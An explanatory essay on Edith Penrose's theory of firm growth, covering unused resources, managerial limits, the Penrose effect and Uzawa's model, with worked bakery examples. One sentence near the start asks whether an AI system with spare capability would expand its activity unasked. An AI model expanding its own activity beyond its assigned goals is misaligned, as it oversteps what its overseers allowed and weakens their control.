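# Unused managerial resources as the engine of firm growth: Edith Penrose's theory and its application to AI systems

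## What did Penrose want to explain, and how did she picture a firm?

In *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959), the American-born economist Edith Penrose (1914–1996) set out to explain why business firms expand and why they can do so only at a limited pace. She looked for the answer inside the firm. A company's people and equipment can nearly always do more than the company has them do, and its managers have a reason to find work for that spare capacity. But the same managers must plan and run whatever the company takes on, and their limited time restricts how fast it can grow. Langlois (2024), in *Edith Penrose*, puts the book's citations at more than 46,000, most of them in management and business strategy, while economists, the audience Penrose thought she was writing for, hardly know it. One can similarly ask whether an AI system with spare capability would expand its activity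 even if nobody had given it a goal of growing.

Penrose wanted to explain why firms grow and what limits how fast they do. Economists of the 1950s already had a theory of firm size, which asked how much a firm would produce once it had adjusted to the prices it faced. Michie and Oughton (2024), in *Edith Penrose's influence on economic analysis, strategic management and political economy*, quote a 1984 lecture in which she recalled asking whether something "inherent in the very nature of any firm" limited its rate of growth. In a later foreword to her book, she added the question of whether the same thing also made the firm grow. A company of fifty people may double in a year while a company of fifty thousand does not grow, and knowing the most efficient size for either would not explain the difference.

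### How the book came about

Penrose came to study the growth of firms more or less by accident. Born Edith Tilton in Los Angeles, she earned an economics degree at Berkeley in 1936, worked as a researcher at the International Labour Office in Geneva and then for the American ambassador in wartime London, and joined the US delegation to the United Nations after the war. In 1947 her husband, the economist Ernest Penrose, took a chair at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore, and she enrolled there as a graduate student. She wrote her 1951 doctorate on the international patent system, supervised by Fritz Machlup, an Austrian émigré economist. Machlup and the head of the department, G. H. Evans, had won a grant from the Merrill Foundation to study how firms grow. Most of that project was empirical, and Penrose took on the theoretical part.

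Penrose had no special interest in firms. In an interview reproduced in *Edith Penrose's 'The Theory of the Growth of the Firm'* (Pitelis, 2009), she said that she had to earn some money and that growth "seemed interesting". She then read and thought for nine months before realising that the theory of the firm she had learned as a student was not relevant to the problem.

In the summer of 1954, Penrose spent six weeks inside the Hercules Powder Company, a maker of explosives and chemicals that American courts had separated from DuPont in 1912. There she could watch managers decide what to do next with the plant, chemists and customers they already had. She intended the case for the book, but it came out separately as *The Growth of the Firm* (1960). She said it was left out because of its length, but Pattit, Pattit and Spender (2024) report in *Edith T. Penrose* that the editors cut it against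 her wishes. The article begins with a short summary of her whole theory, which she apologised might sound dogmatic or trite.

### The firm of price theory

In the theory Penrose had learned, a firm amounts to a cost curve. Suppose a firm makes *q* units a year at a total cost of *C(q)* and sells each unit at a market price *p*. Its profit is *pq − C(q)*, and its owner maximizes it by expanding until the cost of one more unit has risen to *p*. As long as this cost rises beyond some level of output, the firm has a definite best size. If the price goes up, or a new machine shifts the curve, the best size changes, and the economist compares the old size with the new one.

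Time does not appear in the equation. It does not explain why a firm should take ten years over the move rather than one, and once the firm has reached its best size, it has no reason to grow further until something outside it changes. Firms differ only in their costs. Pattit and colleagues trace this picture to the "equilibrium firm" that the Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou introduced in 1928. It displaced Alfred Marshall's older picture, in which the firms in an industry are like trees in a forest, each with its own character and at its own stage of life. By the time Penrose did her reading, the economists' firm "had no 'insides', so to speak", as she put it in the 1984 lecture.

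Economists had built the standard theory of the firm to explain prices and quantities, and Penrose did not call it wrong. She promised in her book to leave it alone "so long as it cultivates its own garden and we cultivate ours". Elsewhere she said that trying to reconcile it with her own theory would be like trying to reconcile football with cricket because both are ball games.

For many purposes the two theories don't conflict. An economist predicting how a sugar tax will affect the price of jam has little need to know how a jam factory is managed. But both theories bear on firm size. A firm can always build another plant, so economists had to explain why the cost of a further unit would rise at all. They usually said that one management team can oversee only so much. *Fritz Machlup's Methodology and The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (Connell, 2007) sets out passages in which Penrose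 accepted this for a firm where nobody learns anything, because costs must rise at some point if knowledge is fixed. But managers do learn, and they reorganise the work as they go, so the cost curve shifts while the firm is still moving along it. A firm therefore has no best size at which to settle, only a limit on how much it can expand in any one period, and that limit changes from one period to the next.

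Lazonick (2020), in *Is the Most Unproductive Firm the Foundation of the Most Efficient Economy*, draws a much more combative conclusion and presents Penrose's theory as an "antidote" to what the textbooks teach. That goes further than Penrose did. Lazonick has a point about firm size, on which Penrose and the textbooks give different answers, but she offered no rival theory of how markets set prices.

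### Resources and the services they yield

Langlois suggests that Penrose had learned from Machlup to define a word like "firm" to suit the question being asked. Penrose wanted to explain growth, so she needed a definition that identified what grows. She defined the firm as an administrative organisation that holds a collection of productive resources.

Administration distinguishes the firm from the market. A bakery's manager can tell her driver where to go this morning, but she can only offer the flour mill a price. People inside a firm work to plans that someone in the firm has drawn up and has the authority to carry out, and the firm extends as far as that kind of coordination does. What it sells matters much less. Penrose called a firm's present products "an incident in the development of its basic potentialities", and observed that many companies no longer made the products that had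 first made their name. Her book covers only incorporated industrial firms that private owners run for profit and that the state does not regulate.

A resource is anything durable that the firm holds and can use, such as a machine, a patent, a skilled worker or a management team. People count as resources, although no firm owns them, because the firm loses something lasting when an experienced employee leaves. A service is what a resource does when somebody uses it. Penrose insisted that the inputs to production are services, never the resources themselves.

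The bakery's delivery van is a resource. Carrying bread to shops between five and nine in the morning is a service. The same van could provide other services, such as carrying flour, a neighbour's parcels, or wedding cakes on Saturdays. Because the bakery could not buy a third of a van, it also has the van for the rest of the day. The bakery's unused services are those that its resources could yield but that it does not currently use.

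Some of the van's possible uses are unknown when the bakery buys it. After a year on the road, the driver has noticed that the cafés along the route run out of bread by noon, so the van can now make a midday round. The bakery can do more than before without having bought anything new. Penrose thought this happened all the time, because what a resource can do depends on the knowledge of the people who use it, and they learn more by working with it. Something similar happened on a larger scale at Hercules, which treated cotton to make explosives and found that it could sell a version of the same material to makers of car lacquer.

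Economists had generally treated a resource and its service as one thing, so more output had to come from more inputs or from a better technique developed elsewhere. Once the two are separated, a firm can have room to grow that does not appear in any list of what it owns. Pattit and colleagues regard this separation as perhaps the deepest assumption in the book, but they acknowledge its drawback. A firm can count its vans, but nobody can count the uses that someone might think of for them, and Penrose gave no rule for calculating the quantity of services from a given stock of resources.

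Machlup, too, worried that the idea was too broad. In a letter of November 1955, quoted by Connell, he urged her to limit "productive services" to the work of managers, entrepreneurs and executives, because he thought it safer to define a concept too narrowly than too broadly. She seems not to have fully taken his advice. In her Hercules article, she counts the services of labour and "even machines" as productive services, along with those of management. The broad definition suits her argument better, because idle machine time can then play the same part in it as idle expertise. But she agreed with Machlup that managers' work has a special place in the argument.

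### What managers do and what they see

Penrose divided that work into two kinds. Managerial services are running present operations and planning and carrying out expansion. Entrepreneurial services are noticing new opportunities and deciding to pursue them. She included ideas for products and locations, changes of technology, raising money and recruiting new managers in this second kind. At the bakery, drawing up the rota is a managerial service. Deciding to try the cafés at noon is an entrepreneurial one, but working out the new route and finding someone to drive it is managerial. The terms describe work rather than job titles, so one person may supply both kinds, and a driver who proposes the midday round has supplied an entrepreneurial service.

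When an owner passes up a good opening, Penrose preferred to say that the firm is short of a productive service, much as it might be short of ovens. An economist of the older school might say that the owner has failed to maximise profit. On Penrose's view, a company can have plenty of equipment and able administrators and still fail to grow, because nobody in it supplies the imagination or the willingness to take risks.

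What a firm can do next therefore depends on its managers as well as its resources. Penrose used the term "productive opportunity" for all the uses of a firm's resources that its managers can see and are able and willing to act on. The bakery's manager might not supply the cafés because she doesn't know about them, because she prefers to keep her afternoons free, or because she has nobody who can organise the round. A competitor across the street, with the same van and the same cafés within reach, may have quite a different productive opportunity.

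This is also why Penrose treated the environment as something that managers perceive. *50th Anniversary of Penrose (1959) Dynamic Resource-Based Approach* (Mahoney, 2009) reports that she called it an "image" in the entrepreneur's mind. For Penrose, this image explains the firm's decisions, because a manager acts on what she expects and finds out afterwards whether she was right. If the cafés do not want bread at noon, the bakery will soon find out, and its manager will have to revise her picture. Some of the relevant facts do not exist until the firm has acted, as when a new product creates a demand that no survey could have found beforehand. An outside economist with excellent market data could therefore know more than the manager about the state of trade and still fail to predict what the firm will do.

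P. W. S. Andrews, an Oxford economist who reviewed the book in 1961, thought Penrose had conceded too much by ruling out generalisations about firms' economic environment at the start. In a passage that Pitelis quotes, he wrote that a theory of how firms grow should surely involve them. His complaint has some force, although Penrose did accept that growing demand for a firm's existing products strongly influences where it expands, and she thought that in the short run it could outweigh everything else. A theory that places opportunity partly in managers' heads is hard to disprove. If a firm with plenty of idle capacity fails to grow, one can always reply that its managers saw no opening. Pattit and colleagues consider such firms, which otherwise look just like growing ones, the most serious difficulty she left unresolved. To test the theory, a researcher needs a sign of unused services and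 a measure of managerial capacity that do not depend on knowing whether the firm grew.

Penrose argued that a firm's resources could at any time yield services that nobody in the firm is using. As people in the firm work with those resources, they learn, and what they learn adds to the unused services. Managers look for profitable ways to use these services, so they take on new activities. How fast they can do this depends on how much managerial capacity they can spare from running the existing business.

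## Why does a firm always have unused resources?

The fifth chapter of *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* deals with "inherited" resources, those a firm already holds when its managers decide what to do next. If every firm has unused services, every firm has a reason to expand, whatever is happening in its market. A firm that fully used everything it held would lose that reason and could stop growing. Penrose thought this would never happen, because firms have to acquire resources in whole units, resources work best on specialised jobs, and people keep finding new uses for what they already have.

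### Machines that do not match

Suppose a bakery sells 100 batches of bread a week, and every batch goes through a mixer, an oven and a wrapping machine. A mixer can handle 40 batches a week, an oven 60 and a wrapping machine 100, so the bakery needs three mixers, two ovens and one wrapping machine. The wrapping machine is busy all week, but the three mixers together could handle 120 batches, and so could the two ovens. The bakery pays for the capacity to mix and bake 20 more batches a week whether it uses it or not.

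So the manager finds customers for another 20 batches. The mixers and ovens are now full, but one wrapping machine can't handle 120 batches. She buys a second, and now has the capacity to wrap another 80. To use all of it, she would have to sell 200 batches a week. That would keep five mixers fully busy, but it would also require four ovens, which could bake another 40 batches.

| Batches a week | Mixers (idle capacity) | Ovens (idle capacity) | Wrapping machines (idle capacity) |
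|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 (20) | 2 (20) | 1 (0) |
| 120 | 3 (0) | 2 (0) | 2 (80) |
| 200 | 5 (0) | 4 (40) | 2 (0) |
| 240 | 6 (0) | 4 (0) | 3 (60) |
| 300 | 8 (20) | 5 (0) | 3 (0) |
| 600 | 15 (0) | 10 (0) | 6 (0) |

If one machine handles *k* batches a week and the bakery makes *q*, it needs *q/k* machines, rounded up to a whole number *n*. Its idle capacity is *nk − q*, which is zero only when *k* divides *q* exactly. All three kinds of machine are full at once only when *q* is a common multiple of 40, 60 and 100. The smallest common multiple is 600, so a bakery that sells 100 batches would have to grow sixfold to have no idle machine capacity.

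Adding more kinds of resource makes this worse. If the bakery also delivers its bread, in vans that each carry 70 batches a week, the smallest output that fully uses everything rises from 600 to 4,200 batches a week. In a 1955 article quoted by Pitelis, Penrose concluded that a firm would have to produce "on a vast scale" to use all the services of the resources it needed even for a small output. In her book she compared the manager's task to a jigsaw puzzle in which some awkward corners always stick out.

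This arithmetic dates back at least to 1832, when Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed early computing machines, pointed out that a factory should employ workers in multiples of the number that keeps every stage of production busy. A century later the economists Austin Robinson and Sargent Florence developed the same idea, which Robinson called the "balance of processes". Jacobsen (2013), in *On Robinson, Penrose, and the resource-based view*, argues that Robinson significantly influenced Penrose and that scholars have neglected this influence. Penrose used the common multiple to explain why a firm of any size would have a reason to grow, whereas Babbage, Robinson and Florence had mostly used it to explain why large factories have lower costs.

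### Specialists

Unlike the machines in the example, most resources can do several jobs, though they usually do best when they stick to one. In a small bakery, the same person might mix the dough, serve customers and ice the occasional wedding cake. Someone who only iced cakes would be faster and better at it, but the bakery would need enough cake orders to fill her week.

Say she can ice 50 cakes a week and the bakery sells 20. She can work behind the counter for the other three days, but then the bakery is paying for a skilled cake decorator and, most of the week, getting a shop assistant. Her most valuable service goes unused on those days even though she is busy. Penrose thought that managers would try above all to make full use of services like this one, so the bakery's manager has a reason to look for more cake orders. A manager who only checked whether everyone had something to do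 would miss that reason.

If she finds them, the bakery can divide the work further. It might hire someone who only makes sugar flowers, and that person would need orders for several hundred cakes to keep busy. Penrose called this a "virtuous circle", in which specialising raises the output at which a firm would fully use its resources, and producing more lets the firm specialise more. In the table, the target was fixed at 600 batches, but with specialisation it rises as the bakery grows.

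A firm also has more kinds of resources than it appears to. Economists usually sort resources into land, labour and capital, but Penrose considered these headings a convenience and thought they could be subdivided as far as the problem required. Two bakers on the same wage may be good at different things, and two ovens of the same model may heat differently. The manager has to match particular bakers and ovens to the work, which is harder than matching a number of bakers to a number of ovens.

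### What people learn on the job

Suppose the bakery does reach 600 batches a week and fills all its machines. Then the bakers find a better way to load the ovens, so each oven can handle 66 batches a week instead of 60. The ten ovens can now bake 660 batches, which leaves capacity for 60 unused. The manager can't get rid of an oven, because nine would handle only 594. The smallest weekly output that fills every machine has risen from 600 batches to 6,600.

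The bakery had no idle capacity on Monday but has some by Friday, though it has bought nothing and its customers have not changed their orders. Pitelis (2009) notes more generally, in *An Introduction to Penrose's Life and Contribution*, that learning inside a firm can create excess resources even if the firm starts with none. Learning matters to Penrose's argument because indivisibility alone would let a firm eventually reach a point where it had no unused resources, whereas a firm whose employees are still learning would not stay there.

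Better loading gives the bakery more of a service it already used, but people also find new services, as the delivery driver did with the cafés. The services they can find depend on what they have been working with. Kor and Mahoney (2004), in *Edith Penrose's (1959) Contributions to the Resource-based View of Strategic Management*, quote Penrose as saying that the resources people deal with partly shape their abilities. A baker who has spent five years with a stone oven knows things about slow baking that a baker with a conveyor oven had no reason to learn. Two bakeries that started with the same staff but different ovens will later see different opportunities. Managers learn too, and once a new activity is running smoothly, they have time to plan another.

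Larger firms also pay people to look for new services. During the Second World War, Hercules developed a cellulose gum to replace a lubricant it could no longer obtain. Langlois recounts that the company was sure the gum had many other uses but didn't know what they were, so it advertised in the trade press, challenging readers to think of some. Soon a wide variety of companies were buying the gum for largely unrelated products.

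### Which way the firm grows

Unused services are always of a particular kind, so they influence what a firm expands into as well as whether it expands. An idle oven, for example, gives a bakery a reason to bake something but no reason to open a car wash. Penrose called unused services "a selective force in determining the direction of expansion", and wrote in the abstract of her Hercules article that unused resources "largely determine" that direction.

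To describe the direction of a firm's growth, Penrose used the term "technological base" for the machines, processes, skills and raw materials that are used together in one kind of production, however many products result. A bakery could make bread, pizza bases and dog biscuits from its existing base, even though it would sell them to different people. Jam would need another base, even if the bakery's customers bought it from the same shelf as their bread. Penrose expected firms to move more readily into products that use their existing base than into products that need a new one. To build a second base, a firm has to become competent in a significantly different technology.

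This argument depends on resources being better suited to some uses than others. Mahoney notes that if resources were completely non-specific, a firm could in principle produce anything. A company with only cash could enter any business, and knowing how much spare cash it had would not help predict which. The more specialised a resource is, the easier it is to predict what its owner will do with it. Penrose also thought that specialised technical competence gave a firm its strongest and most lasting position, and that many of the largest companies had diversified on that basis. If so, the firms whose direction is easiest to predict are often the successful ones.

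A new activity rarely fits the old resources exactly. A bakery that starts making dog biscuits will need a cutting machine, which comes in only one size. The machine will have unused capacity of its own, and the manager will soon look for other products it could cut.

Demand matters too, but Penrose thought that in the long run there was no clear line between growth that came from a firm's resources and growth that came from demand. Hercules's sales of cellulose gum, for example, depended on both its chemistry and its customers' problems. Knowing a firm's technological base may therefore not be enough to predict its markets. Anyone who knew Hercules well in 1940 might have guessed that its next product would involve cellulose, but would have had little chance of naming the industries that would buy it.

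Researchers risk inferring a firm's base from the very move it is supposed to explain. After a chemical company has expanded from explosives into lacquers, a researcher can easily say that the two share a base, but could have said the same about explosives and paper if the company had gone into paper. To predict a firm's move, the researcher has to write down what the base consists of beforehand. Penrose's definition helps because it refers to machines, skills and materials that can be observed, but it does not settle how closely two activities must be related to count as one base.

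### Can a firm come close to full use?

Using every machine to its full capacity is a very strict standard. If each wrapping machine in the original example handled 97 batches a week instead of 100, the smallest output that filled all the mixers, ovens and wrapping machines would rise from 600 batches a week to 11,640. But at 480 batches, twelve mixers and eight ovens would be full, and five wrapping machines would have room for only five more batches, too small a gap to justify enlarging the business. Perfect balance is rare, but a firm can come close enough for practical purposes at a much smaller size.

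A larger bakery can also leave a smaller share of its machinery idle, because at any size it never needs to leave more than part of one mixer, one oven and one wrapping machine unused. Its mixers are idle for a sixth of the time at 100 batches a week, but at 10,000 batches each of the three kinds of machine would be idle for less than one per cent of the time. If indivisibility were the only source of unused resources, large firms would have proportionately much less reason to grow than small ones.

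In practice, a bakery of that size would buy larger machines rather than 250 small mixers, perhaps automated lines that mix 4,000 batches each. It would need three, which could handle 12,000 batches, so they would again be idle for a sixth of the time. This is an example of Penrose's circle of specialisation, and it is a reasonable answer as long as the units a firm buys get larger as the firm grows. Where they don't, as in a chain of identical small shops, a large firm could get quite close to balance.

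The business historian Alfred Chandler wrote in *The Visible Hand* (1977), in a passage that Langlois quotes, that large manufacturers had more kinds of operating unit than other businesses and rarely ran them all at the same speed and capacity. He thought this imbalance put them under constant pressure to grow. Chandler knew this history in great detail, and his account suggests that size alone had not corrected the imbalance. But he cited Penrose in making this point, so his account isn't an independent test of her idea.

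A firm that learns slowly is a harder case for Penrose's theory. If a brickworks has made the same brick in the same kilns for thirty years, its managers have had plenty of time to match the kilns to the clay pit and the lorries, and its workers discovered most of what there was to discover long ago. Such a firm might come close to balance and stay there. Penrose could reply that the kilns have uses nobody has thought of yet. They probably do, but so does almost any object, and people have no reason to act on a use they haven't thought of.

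The word "unused" covers two claims of different strength. In the broad sense, which includes undiscovered services, a firm always has unused services more or less by definition. It is much less certain that every firm always has unused services that its managers know about and think worth the trouble, which are the only ones they will act on. *Penrose's "unused services"*, an article that uses Sun Tzu to interpret the idea, argues that managers generally tend to overlook how such services arise. If that is right, a firm could have many unused services and still not grow. Penrose's theory allows for this, since services that managers overlook are not part of the firm's productive opportunity.

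### Renting by the hour

A firm can rent a resource instead of buying a whole unit. A bakery, for example, can hire a van for the morning. Twenty-five years ago, a company that ran a website had to own enough servers for its busiest day, and many of them sat idle the rest of the time. Now it can rent computing by the hour from a cloud provider and stop paying when the rush is over, which for this company largely removes one of the clearest cases of indivisibility.

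Robinson had already seen that small firms could escape the problem in a similar way. A firm too small to keep a large machine busy could send that part of the work to a specialist, if enough other firms did the same to keep the specialist in business. The specialist then has to keep the machine busy. Cloud providers have a similar problem, because they have to build data centres in large units and ahead of demand. Their customers are busy at different times, so the providers need less spare capacity in total than the customers would need separately, but what remains is concentrated in a few companies. Penrose's argument about machines therefore applies more to the providers than to their customers.

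Renting also keeps a firm from having idle equipment when its workers learn to use that equipment better. If the bakers find a better way to load the ovens, a bakery that owns its ovens will have some idle, while one that rents oven time by the hour will rent fewer hours. The manager who rents may still decide to bake more because baking now costs less, but price theory already describes that effect, and she has no unused oven time that she has already paid for.

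A firm can hand over only some of its work to others. George Richardson, an economist who built on Penrose's work, distinguished activities that call for similar knowledge from activities that merely depend on each other. Langlois gives the example of a rifle, which needs a wooden stock and a metal barrel, although woodworkers and metalworkers have different skills. Richardson expected separate firms to do such dissimilar work and to coordinate through contracts or the market. A gunmaker organized this way would buy the stocks and make the barrels itself, because its own people know about metal. It would get rid of some idle woodworking machines, but it would keep the work in which its employees were most likely to go on learning and so find new uses for the firm's resources.

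Machinery has become more divisible before, and large firms did not disappear. Steam engines and water wheels supplied power in large units, and a whole factory often had to run off one of them. Small electric motors later let a workshop have only as much power as it needed, yet big factories survived, so something other than indivisible machines must have kept them big.

Penrose thought that much of a firm's unused resources consisted of what people had learned by working there. Kor and Mahoney quote her remark that "experience itself can never be transmitted", meaning that some of what a person learns on the job cannot be put into words and taught to someone else. A bakery can hire a consultant for a day, but the consultant won't know which cafés run out of bread by noon. Even if the bakery rented every machine it used, it would still employ a driver and a manager who knew more about the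 business than they had a year earlier, and it would pay them for the whole week.

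## How can managers be both the source of growth and its limit?

At any one time, the managers a firm already has limit how far it can expand, because newly hired managers don't yet know the firm. A bakery can buy another oven this week, and it will bake as well as the old ones. It can hire another manager almost as quickly, but she won't know which supplier is always late or which of her colleagues hates surprises. Penrose built the fourth chapter of her book on this difference, and its title refers to a "receding managerial limit". The limit recedes because managers who have completed one expansion have time and experience to spare for the next.

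### Why hiring is not enough

To open a second shop, someone must choose the site, work out how many ovens it needs, hire the staff and decide who will look after the first shop meanwhile. The bakery could pay a consultant to draw up a plan, but its own managers would still have to decide whether to adopt it. *The Dynamics of Japanese Firm Growth in U.S. Industries* (Tan and Mahoney, 2007) quotes Penrose as saying that managers must "at least know and approve" the firm's plans, even if they don't control every detail. Every expansion therefore takes up some of the existing managers' time. In her Hercules article, Penrose called this a "fundamental limit", which would remain even if the firm could buy everything else it needed.

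Penrose thought that managers become useful to a firm partly by working with one another, so hiring more managers may not be enough for the bakery, even if a newcomer is abler than anyone already there. In a passage that Kor and Mahoney quote, she described a management group as "something more than a collection of individuals". After six years, the bakery's manager knows that when the head baker warns that the rolls will be a bit late, he means an hour, so she sends the van to the cafés first. Nobody has written this down, and a complete manual of such things would be out of date before anyone finished it. In a 1955 article quoted by Pitelis, Penrose wrote that executives with experience inside a firm "can only be found within that firm".

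Newcomers learn mostly from people who already know the business, and while the manager is showing a recruit how things work, she can't plan the new shop. The existing managers therefore limit both how much the bakery can take on this year and how many new managers it will have next year. The bakery can't easily avoid this by training a reserve of managers in advance, because people learn to run a shop largely by running one, and a firm that isn't expanding has few such jobs to give them.

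A firm can exceed this limit by hiring twenty managers at once, but Penrose argued that it would become less efficient and its growth would be unprofitable. How soon this happens depends on what the firm is doing. The managers of a chain that has opened ninety-nine identical shops might approve the hundredth in an afternoon, while starting to make jam could occupy them for months. Penrose accepted that the managerial work needed for each dollar of expansion would vary with the kind of expansion, its relation to what the firm already did, market conditions and the method the firm used to expand.

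One such method is to buy another bakery, whose managers already know one another. Penrose agreed that acquisitions let a firm grow faster. But the buyer's own managers still have to do much of the work of finding a suitable bakery, negotiating the purchase and deciding how the two businesses will work together. She expected firms that grow by acquisition to grow in large steps with plateaus in between, and firms that build up their own business to grow more smoothly.

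### How the limit recedes

Suppose the bakery's manager spends two days a week on the second shop for the six months before it opens and the six months after. By the end of that year, the shop needs only half a day of her week. She had to choose the site and fit the ovens only once, and she has seen most of the remaining problems before. The first time flour went to the wrong shop, sorting it out took an afternoon, but the driver now has a delivery list. Penrose wrote that the managerial services a firm uses for planning are "gradually released" like this.

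The bakery has also gained managerial services. The woman it hired to run the second shop has had a year to learn the business and can now train somebody else. The original manager has learned how to open a shop. Pitelis quotes Penrose's 1955 argument that the services a firm's managers can provide tend to increase between the making of a plan and its completion. The bakery had one experienced manager when it planned the second shop and now has two, neither of whom is fully occupied.

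These unused managerial services give the bakery a reason to expand again, as an idle oven would. But an oven stays idle until somebody thinks of something to bake in it, while a manager with a day and a half to spare can look for the next project herself and then plan it.

Something similar happened at Hercules on a much larger scale. The company expanded to supply explosives during the First World War. When demand collapsed afterwards, it had, in Penrose's words, far more "plant, organization, and accumulated funds" than the explosives business could use. It had been adapting its treated cotton for other industries since 1917, and by 1923 it was well established in that business. A fall in demand, rather than the completion of a plan, left the organisation with too little to do. Plant and money were also idle, so one can't tell how much of the push into new business came from Hercules's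 managers.

### The arithmetic of a chain of bakeries

A small model shows how the source and the limit fit together. It is an illustration and not Penrose's own, since she used no mathematics. Suppose a chain has *S* shops, and its managers can together supply *M* days of work a week. Running a shop takes *a* days of their time each week, and opening a new one takes *b* days a week for a year. After running the existing shops, the managers have *M − aS* days left for expansion, enough to open *(M − aS)/b* shops in the year. The growth rate is therefore

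*g = (M − aS) / (bS)*

With 100 shops, 100 days of managers' time a week, *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 2, the managers spend 80 days running the shops and have 20 left. That is enough to open ten shops, so the chain grows by 10 per cent. Growth in the second year depends on how many managers have matured and how much of the work has become routine.

| | Managers' days (*M*) | Shops (*S*) | Days to run each shop (*a*) | Days left over | Growth |
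|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 | 100 | 0.8 | 20 | 10% |
| Second year, no new capacity | 100 | 110 | 0.8 | 12 | 5.5% |
| Second year, 5% more capacity | 105 | 110 | 0.8 | 17 | 7.7% |
| Second year, 5% more capacity and better routines | 105 | 110 | 0.7 | 28 | 12.7% |

In the second and third rows, managers limit growth. The chain has grown by 10 per cent while its managerial capacity has grown by less, so running the existing shops takes up more of the managers' time and leaves less for opening new ones. Rapid growth in the first year has therefore slowed growth in the second. Economists now call this the Penrose effect. Tan and Mahoney add that experienced managers in a fast-growing firm have little time to train newcomers, so opening too many shops this year can also reduce the growth of *M*.

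In the last row, managers drive growth. Saving a tenth of a day on each of 110 shops frees eleven days a week, more than twice what the chain gained from its new managers. As long as *b* stays the same, growth speeds up whenever *M/S − a*, the spare managerial time per shop, increases. This would happen even without better routines if managerial capacity grew faster than the firm. *The managerial limit to the growth of Firms revisited* (Gander, 2010) attributes to Penrose the hypothesis that managerial capacity does grow faster. Growth is also slower when the new activity is less familiar. If the chain moved into something that took its managers four days a week per site instead of two, the first year's growth would be 5 per cent instead of 10.

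The formula gives the fastest growth the managers could handle. A chain might well grow more slowly, because it lacks customers or because its managers prefer to work less. Penrose also saw the managers' spare days as a reason to look for ways to use them, which the formula leaves out.

### A limit on the rate, not the size

Penrose wrote that "growth is a process; size is a state". She thought managers limited how much a firm could grow in a year, but saw "nothing inherent in the nature of the firm" to stop it from expanding indefinitely, as long as it had time to adapt its administration. Hercules had a thousand employees and nine plants in 1913. By 1956 it had 11,365 employees and 22 plants in the United States, although its fixed assets had grown by only a little over 5 per cent a year. This fits her view but doesn't prove it, because Hercules paid for virtually all its growth out of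 its own funds. A shortage of money might have limited it as easily as a shortage of managers.

The model also shows when a limit on the rate of growth becomes a limit on size. Suppose the chain always gains five days of managerial capacity for every ten shops it opens, as it did in the example. Ten more shops take eight days a week to run, so each expansion uses more managerial time than it eventually provides. The chain would grow more and more slowly and never reach 167 shops. If better routines lowered *a* to 0.7, the ceiling would rise to 250 shops. At 0.5, each new shop would provide as much managerial time as it used, so there would be no ceiling, and the chain could open 25 shops every year indefinitely.

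Penrose's claim about size therefore depends on growth bringing in enough managerial capacity to run what the firm has added. She expects this because managers learn and reorganise the work, but that expectation is based on experience with actual firms and doesn't follow from the argument about teamwork. Many companies have become far bigger than one group of people could supervise directly. But a firm whose new branches continued to need help from head office could reach a maximum size even if its managers kept learning.

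Penrose also distinguished economies of size, the lower costs of a large firm, from economies of growth, which come from having services to spare for something new. A bakery of any size with an idle oven and an idle manager can start making dog biscuits more cheaply than a newcomer can. Once the biscuits have their own oven and manager, that advantage may be gone, and the biscuit business might do just as well as a separate company. If a large company's advantages in expansion are economies of growth, breaking it up will often not reduce efficiency. Penrose thought this was illustrated by Hercules, which kept growing after the courts separated it from DuPont.

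### Uzawa's cost of growing quickly

Hirofumi Uzawa, a Japanese mathematical economist, treated the managerial limit as a cost. Two of his articles, from 1968 and 1969, have "Penrose effect" in the title, according to the HET Website, a reference site on the history of economic thought. The 1969 article became the standard reference.

Firms don't jump straight to their best size and afterwards only replace what wears out, but the usual theory of investment implied that they should if they could buy as much capital as they liked at a fixed price. Uzawa therefore assumed that a firm's productive capacity doesn't rise in proportion to its spending on expansion, and that each addition costs more the faster the firm tries to grow.

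Let *z* be the growth rate of capacity, and let *φ(z)* be what the firm must spend per unit of existing capacity to grow at that rate. If expanding posed no difficulty, *φ(z)* would equal *z*, so a firm with $100 of capacity could add $10 of capacity for $10. In Uzawa's version, the curve gets steeper as *z* increases. A made-up example of such a curve is *φ(z) = z + 4z²*.

 

With those numbers, the firm pays $6 to add $5 of capacity, $14 to add $10 and $36 to add $20.

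Suppose the firm earns *r* a year on each unit of capacity, its owner could earn *ρ* elsewhere, and the firm grows at a steady rate *z* below *ρ*. Each unit of capacity is then worth

*(r − φ(z)) / (ρ − z)*

The numerator is what the owner can take out this year. Growth reduces it but makes later payments larger, which the denominator reflects. If *r* is 13 per cent and *ρ* is 10 per cent, $100 of capacity is worth $130 with no growth, $140 with growth of 5 per cent and $122 with growth of 8 per cent. The best rate is 5 per cent, at which one more dollar of capacity costs $1.40 to add and is worth $1.40. If *φ(z)* equalled *z*, the value would keep rising as *z* approached 10 per cent, so the owner would always want to grow faster.

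The size of the firm doesn't appear in the formula. A bakery with $1 million of capacity and one with $1 billion would both choose to grow at 5 per cent if they faced the same returns and the same curve. Uzawa reproduced Penrose's distinction between a firm's growth rate and its size. His version also improves on the chain of bakeries by allowing a firm to grow faster than its managers can comfortably handle if it accepts the resulting inefficiency.

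Uzawa explained the idea by comparing a firm to a human body, which has to digest its food and doesn't grow in proportion to how much it eats. In *An Interview with Hirofumi Uzawa*, he told Okuno-Fujiwara and Shell that this was different from the "adjustment costs" that Robert Lucas, Arthur Treadway and others had put into models of investment at about the same time. He thought that in those models part of what a firm buys disappears on the way, whereas he had in mind an organisation that can't change overnight. He accepted, though, that an earlier model of this kind, by Robert Eisner and Robert Strotz, roughly captured his idea technically. The reason $14 buys only $10 of capacity makes little difference to the equations. Adjustment costs have since become a standard part of investment models, usually without any mention of managers.

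### Who named the Penrose effect?

Langlois credits the name "Penrose effect" to Uzawa's 1968 article. Tan and Mahoney instead cite work from 1963 and 1964 by Robin Marris, a British economist who studied companies run by salaried managers. According to *Penrose's The Theory of the Growth of the Firm*, a 2016 article about the book, Marris called it the "Penrose theorem" in 1964. Uzawa said that the Cambridge economist Richard Kahn, a close collaborator of Keynes, suggested "Penrose effect" to him in about 1965. He said Kahn showed him the same idea, worked out in numerical examples, in one of Kahn's oldest notebooks.

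Marris therefore seems to have been the first to name the managerial limit after Penrose. Uzawa made "Penrose effect" the name of a formal model, at Kahn's suggestion. Kahn's role is less certain than the publication dates, because Uzawa was recalling the conversation more than thirty years later.

The two uses of the name also describe different effects. In Uzawa's model, the cost of growth depends only on the firm's current growth rate. A bakery that grew by 15 per cent last year faces the same cost curve as one that didn't grow, and if returns are unchanged, it will choose the same 5 per cent growth this year. Researchers who look for a Penrose effect in company data usually look for fast growth followed by slow growth, which this model doesn't predict.

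### What the equations leave out

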